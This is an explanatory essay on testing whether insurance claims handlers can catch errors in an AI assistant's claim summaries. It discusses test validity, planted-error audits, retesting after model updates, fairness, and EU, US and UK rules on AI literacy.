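Eva knew that she was taking a test and that some of the statements were wrong. Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, which is what people do when trying their hardest, from *typical performance*, which is what they do on an ordinary day. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied this distinction to job performance in 1988. People tend to give their maximum when they know that someone is assessing them, accept that they should try hard, and only have to keep it up for a short time, and all three conditions held for Eva.

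Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found only a weak relationship between supermarket cashiers' speed on a timed test and records of their ordinary shifts. The insurer therefore may not be able to trust a test's ranking, as it could if everyone's performance dropped by the same amount afterwards. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, relate this difference between test and everyday performance to a difference between selection tests. Measures of knowledge and skill test maximum performance, but how someone works from day to day also depends on motivation.

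For the claims handler, the difference comes down to how often she looks:

Share of errors caught at work = share of errors she looks for × share she finds when she looks

Suppose Eva finds 80% of errors when she looks, but at work she opens the right document for half of the summaries that contain an error, so she catches 40%. Her colleague Frank finds 65% when he looks, but he opens the right document 90% of the time, so he catches about 59%. A test that tells both of them to check every statement measures only how many errors they find when they look, and ranks Eva first. The laboratory finding that accuracy with common targets carries over to rare ones doesn't show whether people will look at work, because everyone in those experiments was looking at the images.

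A test like this is generally better at showing who can't yet do the job than who will do it. If a handler has plenty of time, knows that there are errors, and still finds only three of 15, she is unlikely to find more on a busy Friday. Some people, though, may score poorly because they freeze in exams or struggle with unfamiliar software, even if they can do the job.

The tester can make the test more like ordinary work. The part in which Eva had 20 minutes to choose ten files out of 30 already partly measures where she looks. A longer session with fewer errors, in which checking is only one of several tasks, would measure this more fully. But Eva would still know that someone is watching, so the basic problem would remain.

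### When an artificial task misleads

Test designers often replace a real decision with a *proxy task*, a simpler task that is easier to score. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from such a task carry over to real decisions.

In one study, people saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements either with photographs of four similar meals or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, which was to predict what the AI would decide. In the second, people judged the meals themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation.

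The proxy task was misleading about which explanation users would prefer and trust. When people were predicting the AI's decision, they preferred and trusted the similar photographs more, but when they were making their own decisions, they preferred and trusted the list of ingredients more. In the second experiment, people making their own decisions were also better at recognising the AI's mistakes with the photographs, so a designer who chose the explanation they said they trusted more would have left them worse at catching errors.

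Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task forces people to pay attention to the AI, whereas people making a real decision can ignore it. The first part of Eva's test has the same weakness, because she had to think about where the assistant fails when the tester asked her for a forecast. Nobody asks her for one at her desk, and she may open a handwritten file without considering whether the assistant will fail on it.

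That is a reason to include real decisions in the test, as the insurer does, but not to drop the forecasts. Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, not individual people, so their experiments don't show whether someone who predicts an AI's mistakes well also tends to avoid acting on them. The forecasts can also show that a handler relied on the assistant badly because they didn't know its weak spots.

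In a third study, Buçinca and colleagues had people talk through their reasoning as they made decisions. Their comments showed why they trusted one explanation more than another, but talking may also have made them think harder than usual. The insurer should therefore ask Eva for her reasons after each decision rather than during it, though she may still decide more carefully once she expects the question.

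Replacing one kind of test with another can also change the results. Shavelson and colleagues gave 186 pupils the same science tasks in four forms. Observers' scores agreed well with scores from the pupils' notebooks (correlations of .84 and .71), but much less with scores from a computer simulation or short written questions. Correlations between forms averaged .42. An insurer might therefore be able to mark a record of each session instead of paying someone to watch, but it shouldn't assume that a written quiz would give the same results as live claims.

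### How well do scores predict work?

Research on hiring gives a rough idea of how well a test score might predict performance. Sackett and colleagues report an average correlation of .33 between work samples and job performance, which means that scores account for about 11% of the variation in performance. If the same correlation held for handlers, and their scores and performance both followed a normal distribution, 61 of every 100 handlers who scored above the median would also perform above the median at work, compared with 50 if the test had no predictive value.

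The correlation is an average, and it varies between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is above .21 in about nine settings out of ten. At .21, the 61 would drop to 57. An insurer can't know in advance what the correlation would be for its own test.

Experts also disagree about how to calculate these figures. When employers hire people partly by their test scores, those hired have more similar scores than the applicants did, which makes the test look less predictive than it is. Sackett and colleagues correct for this effect only where they have a sound basis for estimating its size, a policy they call conservative estimation. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, challenge that approach to comparing predictors. Correcting more often would raise some of the estimates.

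About 80% of the studies behind such averages tested people who already had the job. They show that good workers tend to score well, but they don't quite show that a test score predicts how well someone will later do the job. Many also measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which could be a serious weakness here. If Eva misses a wrong date and refuses a valid claim, the claimant may give up, and her supervisor would then rate her highly for closing files quickly.

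Verí found no basis for any workplace pass mark on tests of competence with AI. The closest thing to predictive evidence in that review is a link between students' GLAT scores and how well they did on a task that Jin and colleagues had them do with a chatbot. Bogart and colleagues compared their scenario test with practical tasks from the same training course, and Shao and colleagues scored work that they had assigned. None of these teams checked whether people with higher scores caught more errors in their jobs.

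Peh and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own test. They say only the scoring step and the position of the pass mark have any support so far, and that support comes from simulated candidates. Their only evidence linking the test to the job is that its tasks are drawn from descriptions of real work, and they say they still need to compare results with supervisors' judgements.

Eva's manager can therefore defend a narrower claim than the one at the end of the chain. With this version of the assistant, when she knew she was being tested and had enough time, Eva found most of the planted errors, made slightly better decisions than the assistant alone, and stopped the payments that needed stopping. This is useful to know about someone who pays claims, but the insurer still has to find out on the job whether she does the same during ordinary work.

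### Planting errors without warning

The most direct way to find out is to plant errors in ordinary work and compare how many people catch with their test scores. Comparing groups takes less data than judging each person. Suppose the insurer divides a department of 20 handlers into the ten with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. If it plants an error in one of every hundred summaries, each group would see about 180 planted errors in six months. If the high scorers caught 75% and the low scorers 60%, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The true margin would be somewhat wider, because each handler would see 18 of the errors and handlers within each group differ in how many they catch.

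The insurer would have to do this before it used the test to decide who may work with the assistant. If only people who passed could use it, their scores would be too similar for a comparison, and nobody would learn how those who failed would have done. But letting people who failed decide real claims puts claimants at risk, so someone else would have to check their decisions before claimants received them. That review would probably cost more than planting the errors. The insurer would also have to score the handlers on their original decisions, not the corrected ones.

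Planting errors means deceiving staff, at least briefly. The insurer can limit the deception by telling everyone that some summaries will contain planted errors, without saying which ones or when. People may check a little more carefully as a result, but getting their consent is worth it. The insurer should also keep urgent claims out of the study and make sure no invented diagnosis stays in a claimant's record. Managers shouldn't see individual results during the study. Otherwise handlers would have good reason to treat every day as an exam, and the study would measure maximum performance again.

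### Auditing finished work

An audit uses the assistant's real mistakes and involves no deception. An experienced handler takes a random sample of closed claims, decides each one again from the original documents, and only then reads the summary and the first handler's decision. Seeing them earlier could lead her to make the same mistake.

Most of the summaries contain no serious errors. At €40 a file, the insurer could audit 100 typed files for €4,000, and at an error rate of 2% it would find about two summaries with serious errors. If it spent the same money on handwritten files, where 15% of summaries are seriously wrong, it would find about 15. The insurer should therefore audit a larger share of the handwritten files, but it must then give them less weight when it estimates the error rate for the whole office.

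Auditors make mistakes too, so a second auditor should check some of the same files. An audit also means more people will read claimants' medical records, so the insurer should limit who they are and what they can copy. If auditors find a claim that the insurer wrongly refused, the insurer has to reopen it and pay, and an insurer unwilling to do that should not run the audit.

### Testing again after some weeks

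A handler who has just finished a course may do well on the test but later forget most of what they learned. To check for this, the insurer could repeat the error-finding part of the test after eight weeks, with new files. This would take 75 minutes per person, or 25 hours for a department of 20, plus the time to prepare another set of statements.

The new files need to be as hard as the old ones. The simplest way to do this is to prepare two sets and give half the handlers set A first and the other half set B first. If the average score falls in both halves, people have probably got worse, and the fall isn't due to harder files.

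A repeat test is still announced, so it can't show what people do when nobody is watching. It also puts a second burden on staff who may believe they have already proved themselves. The insurer should tell them beforehand whether the second result counts, and it shouldn't withdraw anyone's permissions because of a test it presented as research.

### Testing again when the assistant changes

Peh and colleagues treat a new model as a new version of the test, because changing the model can make the answer keys outdated or the tasks easier or harder. If the department's average score rises after an update, the handlers may have improved, or the assistant may be doing more of the work for them.

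The tester can tell these apart by keeping some *anchor items* the same before and after the update. Statements from stored summaries work well, because the test shows everyone the same text whichever model the office now uses. If scores on the anchor items stay level while scores on the live claims rise, the assistant has probably changed more than the people have. But the tester has to keep the anchor items secret, or people will share the answers and score higher on them.

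The forecasts, decisions and live claims all depend on how the assistant behaves, and together they take 200 minutes per handler. Retesting 20 handlers would take about 67 hours of their time, not counting the work of grading new summaries and repeating the simulations. An insurer whose vendor updates the assistant every month couldn't do this each time. After an ordinary update, it could retest five randomly chosen handlers, then test everyone if those five do much worse than before.

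The handlers don't decide when the vendor updates the assistant. Eva could pass in December and fail in January without changing how she works. She should have time to work with the new version and see examples of its mistakes before the new results count, and someone else should check her riskiest claims until then.

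## What employers and regulators may decide from a score

If Eva fails in January after an update, her manager could send her on a course, stop her paying claims alone, or dismiss her. Her score might justify the course but not the dismissal, which would do far more harm if the score were wrong. The insurer needs stronger evidence as the consequences grow:

| Use of the score | Evidence the insurer needs |
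|---|---|
| Planning training | Group results showing which errors people miss |
| Judging a course | Results from trained and untrained handlers, assigned at random |
| Granting access to a tool | An individual result on that tool, then a trial period with someone checking |
| Appointing someone to oversee a high-risk system | Individual results on that system, repeated after updates, and proof that the person has the time and authority to stop it |
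| Hiring or dismissal | Evidence that scores predict performance in this job and are fair to different groups; for dismissal, also the person's actual work and a chance to improve |

Errors in individual scores matter least when employers use them to plan training. If most of a department overrates the assistant on handwritten files, a session on those files makes sense even if several individual scores are wrong. The full test would take too long for this purpose. It takes 310 minutes, and a one-day course takes perhaps 420, so testing everyone first saves time only if at least 74% turn out not to need the course. The insurer could use the forecasting part alone.

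The insurer could judge a course by randomly assigning half the handlers to take it in March and the other half in May, then testing everyone in April. It could again score omission and commission errors separately.

Unlike the other uses, hiring involves outside applicants who have never worked with the insurer's assistant, so they can't know that it misreads handwriting. The insurer would have to either give every applicant the same examples to study first or leave the forecasts out.

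### Wrongly passing and wrongly failing people

Suppose 100 handlers take the test and 80 of them are competent. The test passes 90% of the competent handlers and 25% of the others:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 72 | 8 |
| Not yet competent | 5 | 15 |

A pass is fairly good evidence of competence here, because 72 of the 77 people who passed are competent. A fail is much weaker evidence of incompetence, because eight of the 23 who failed are competent too. If the insurer sends all 23 on a course, those eight waste a day, but if it dismisses all 23, they lose their jobs.

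A second test would help. If the two results were independent, about 12 people would fail both times, and only about one of them would be competent. But someone who panics in exams will probably panic again, so the real improvement would be smaller.

For decisions about access, the insurer can compare the costs directly. Let q be the chance that a handler is competent given her result, W the cost of letting someone who isn't competent pay claims alone, and V the cost of holding back someone who is. Granting access has an expected cost of (1 − q) × W, and refusing it costs q × V. The insurer should grant access when

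q > W / (W + V)

If a month of unnecessary second signatures costs €600 and a month of unsupervised payments by someone who isn't competent costs €5,400, q has to be above 0.9. A pass puts it at about 0.94, which is enough. If the unsupervised payments would cost €12,000, q has to be above 0.95, so a pass isn't enough. The insurer could then let her pay only small claims without a second signature, which lowers W, and review her work after a month.

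As with the checking rule, the costs should include harm to claimants. Otherwise the insurer will trust people who refuse too many claims.

### Fairness

The overall error rate may not show that a test is unfair to one group. Suppose 20 of the 80 competent handlers work in a second language, and five of the eight people who wrongly fail are in that group. The test wrongly fails 25% of that group and 5% of the other competent handlers. To discover this, the insurer needs another measure of competence, such as an audit of each person's closed claims.

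A test can be checked for questions on which second-language handlers do worse than other people with the same total score. Psychometricians call this difference *differential item functioning*. The check can expose a badly worded question, but not a bias that runs through the whole test, because then the total scores are biased too. Reading hospital letters is part of the job, so the test should require the language skill needed for that, but no more.

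Disabled handlers should have the same help in the test as at work. A blind handler may use software that reads typed text aloud but can't read scanned handwritten notes. If a colleague reads these notes to her at work, someone should read them to her in the test. A handler with dyslexia who reads at two-thirds of the usual speed could have 30 minutes instead of 20 to choose which files to check, and still wouldn't have time to check them all. EU law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers and applicants.

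Scores also depend on whether people have had a chance to practise. *AI skills at work* (Slater, 2026) reports that people in many organisations learn about AI informally, by trial and error. That favours people whose office got an AI assistant early. A UK government report on AI skills singles out small businesses, marginalised groups and areas with less AI training and use as needing attention.

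A low score caused by lack of practice may still be accurate, because the person can't yet do the work. But if an insurer responds by denying an employee access to the AI assistant, she can't get that practice. Supervised access would protect claimants and still let her learn.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has included a duty on AI literacy since 2 February 2025. Article 4 originally required providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally, to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that wording from 27 July 2026. Employers must now take "measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know, how they use the system, and whom it affects. They don't have to guarantee any particular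 level for any individual. The Parliament and Council explain that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller firms.

In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a January presentation to member states, the European Commission described its proposal as ending the binding duty on employers. The final law weakened that duty but kept it. When asked how to measure AI literacy, the Commission suggested continuing with voluntary guidance.

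Article 4 doesn't require employers to test their staff. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers written before the article was amended, states that it creates no obligation to measure employees' knowledge, and the amended version asks for less. Employers don't need certificates either, and can keep an internal record of training.

Under the same guidance, people with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as literate enough, depending on the tool. The engineer who accepts every summary shows why the tool matters.

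An employer that does nothing still takes a legal risk. National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, and the European Commission warns that copying the practices in its public collection doesn't automatically count as compliance. Penalties are more likely if poor training led to an incident. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur adds in its guidance, *AI literacy*, that a lack of AI literacy can be a breach of the duty of care, especially if it causes harm. It recommends recording training and regularly checking whether it worked. Mondaq's legal guide, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Resources in the EU*, suggests that training suited to each role, followed by a short, documented competency test, will be appropriate in most cases.

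The Act requires more of people who oversee high-risk systems, such as AI used for hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article prescribes a test or a pass mark.

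These duties don't apply yet. The amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The handler's assistant is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims handling. But the software that marks her test might be high-risk if the insurer uses it to screen job applicants.

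### Three tiers of AI literacy

Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a brief from a European think tank, suggests how employers could decide what each person needs. It has three cumulative tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | What they should know | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everyone working for the organisation | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, the general risks, and whom to tell about a problem | Awareness training |
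| L1 | People whose job requires an AI system | That system's limits and failures, how to check its output, and when to escalate | Training on that system, with written reasons for choosing it |
| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to monitor the system, recognise malfunctions and bias, and intervene | A competence assessment, reviewed at least yearly or when the system changes |

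The tiers sensibly follow how people use AI rather than their seniority. But the handler would be in L1, where training records are enough, because the law probably doesn't class her assistant as high-risk. An agent that pays claims can do a lot of damage whatever its legal class, so the insurer should assess her as if she were in L2, and do so after each significant update rather than once a year.

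### The American and British frameworks

The US Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* is guidance for employers, workers and training providers, and has no test or pass mark. It covers five areas: understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI, evaluating its outputs, and using it responsibly. Evaluating outputs is the area closest to verification, and includes comparing them with trusted sources and spotting missing steps or faulty logic.

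The framework also has seven principles for teaching, including practice on real tasks and examples from the learner's own job. One principle, which bears on fairness, is that programmes should find out before training starts who lacks a device, broadband or basic digital skills. The US Department of Labor advises checking whether people gain practical skills they can use elsewhere, but leaves employers to decide which skills each role needs.

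Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) lists six skills. Four are about getting work done with AI, such as writing clear instructions and adjusting a tool's settings. The other two are understanding the risks, which helps people decide when to rely on AI, and analysing information, which includes checking outputs and spotting errors. Anyone who completes an approved course covering all six receives a digital badge. Skills England, a government agency, says the courses and badges help employers know that workers can use simple AI tools safely, effectively and responsibly.

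### Badges now or better tests first?

Interface recommends developing a validated way to measure AI literacy before introducing a certificate. In the PDF of its brief, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) argue that no published evidence shows that any AI-literacy programme achieves the purpose of Article 4. Training companies can therefore sell courses that look compliant without finding out whether anyone learned anything. A certificate would make those courses look rigorous. It could also make the problem harder to fix, because once employers hire by it, the people who sell it and hold it have reasons to defend it.

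The best argument for badges and qualifications is that people are already using AI at work with little training. Onrec's *Workers need to learn how to question AI, not just use it* (2026) reports official figures for UK businesses with at least ten employees. About 35% use AI, but only 11% say that more than half their workforce has had AI training. Even if all of that 11% use AI, fewer than a third of the businesses using it have trained most of their staff.

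A small firm can't build a five-hour test, and a validated one might be out of date by the time it was ready. The UK government's *Free AI training for all* describes a plan to train 10 million workers by 2030, with some courses taking under 20 minutes. The OECD describes the training badge as portable evidence of skills for employees and assurance for employers. Portable evidence matters to someone who learned to use AI in one job and wants to prove it in the next. The education charity NCFE has launched two qualifications in workplace AI, which cover critical evaluation as well as practical use.

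The case for training people now is strong, but a badge for finishing a 20-minute course doesn't establish that someone can use AI safely. Even after 20 hours of training, physicians in the Pakistani trial could still be misled by flawed advice. A badge is reasonable evidence that someone has met the basic ideas, so an insurer could use it to skip an introductory session, but shouldn't use it to decide who may pay claims.

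Britain could also use its courses to produce the evidence that Interface wants. It could take 800 people who have signed up, give 400 of them the course now and the other 400 the course a month later, and ask everyone to check a short AI summary with a planted error before the second group starts. The difference between the shares of each group that catch the error would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the course made no difference, the government could change it before millions more people took it.

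### Whose fault is a missed error?

When the handler refuses the shoulder claim because of the wrong date, her manager might argue:

1. The surgeon's letter was in the file, and deciding the claim was her job.
2. A competent handler would have opened the letter.
3. She didn't open it.
4. Therefore she is not competent.

The second premise holds only if a competent person in her position could have done the necessary checks. Suppose she has 450 minutes a day for 30 files, and each needs at least ten minutes. That leaves 150 minutes for full comparisons with the originals. Each comparison takes 40 minutes, so she can do three. If eight files are worth a full comparison, five won't get one. Training might help her choose the best three, but she would still be 170 minutes short of the time needed for all eight.

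This defence is weaker for the shoulder claim, because opening that one letter takes a minute. She had time for it if she knew which letter mattered and could find it easily. But if the assistant lists 60 documents by scan number, she may have needed ten minutes to find it, and the fault is partly in the interface.

The insurer can test these explanations by changing the conditions. Suppose it gives handlers two sets of stored files, each with 20 planted errors. They do one set at the usual pace and the other with twice as much time per file, and the insurer randomly decides which set each person gets at which pace:

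| Errors caught | Usual pace | Twice the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Ivan | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Average of the other handlers | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Hana and Ivan score the same at the usual pace. With more time, Hana catches twice as many errors, as do most of her colleagues, so her workload is probably the cause. Ivan hardly improves, although his colleagues do, so he probably needs training. If Hana's colleagues had caught 15 of the 20 errors at the usual pace, her low score would suggest a problem with how she uses her time. Because each set has only 20 errors, her improvement of 40 percentage points has a margin of error of about 28 points, so the insurer should repeat the comparison before making a serious decision about her. It can test the interface the same way, for example by putting the decisive letter beside the summary for half the files.

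Responsibility depends on what the worker and the employer could each have changed. The US Department of Labor's framework holds workers responsible for the decisions they make with AI, which is fair for checks that Hana had the time and information to make. But only the insurer can reduce her caseload, change the screen or give her authority to stop a payment. Article 26 reflects this division by requiring authority and support as well as competence, though it will apply only to high-risk systems.

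Test records can count against the employer too. If the insurer knows that Ivan failed and still lets him pay claims alone, it can't reasonably blame him alone for the next wrong payment. If it knows that its handlers miss more than half of the planted errors at the usual pace and doesn't change the pace, replacing Hana won't solve the problem, because her replacement would have to handle the same 30 files at the same pace.
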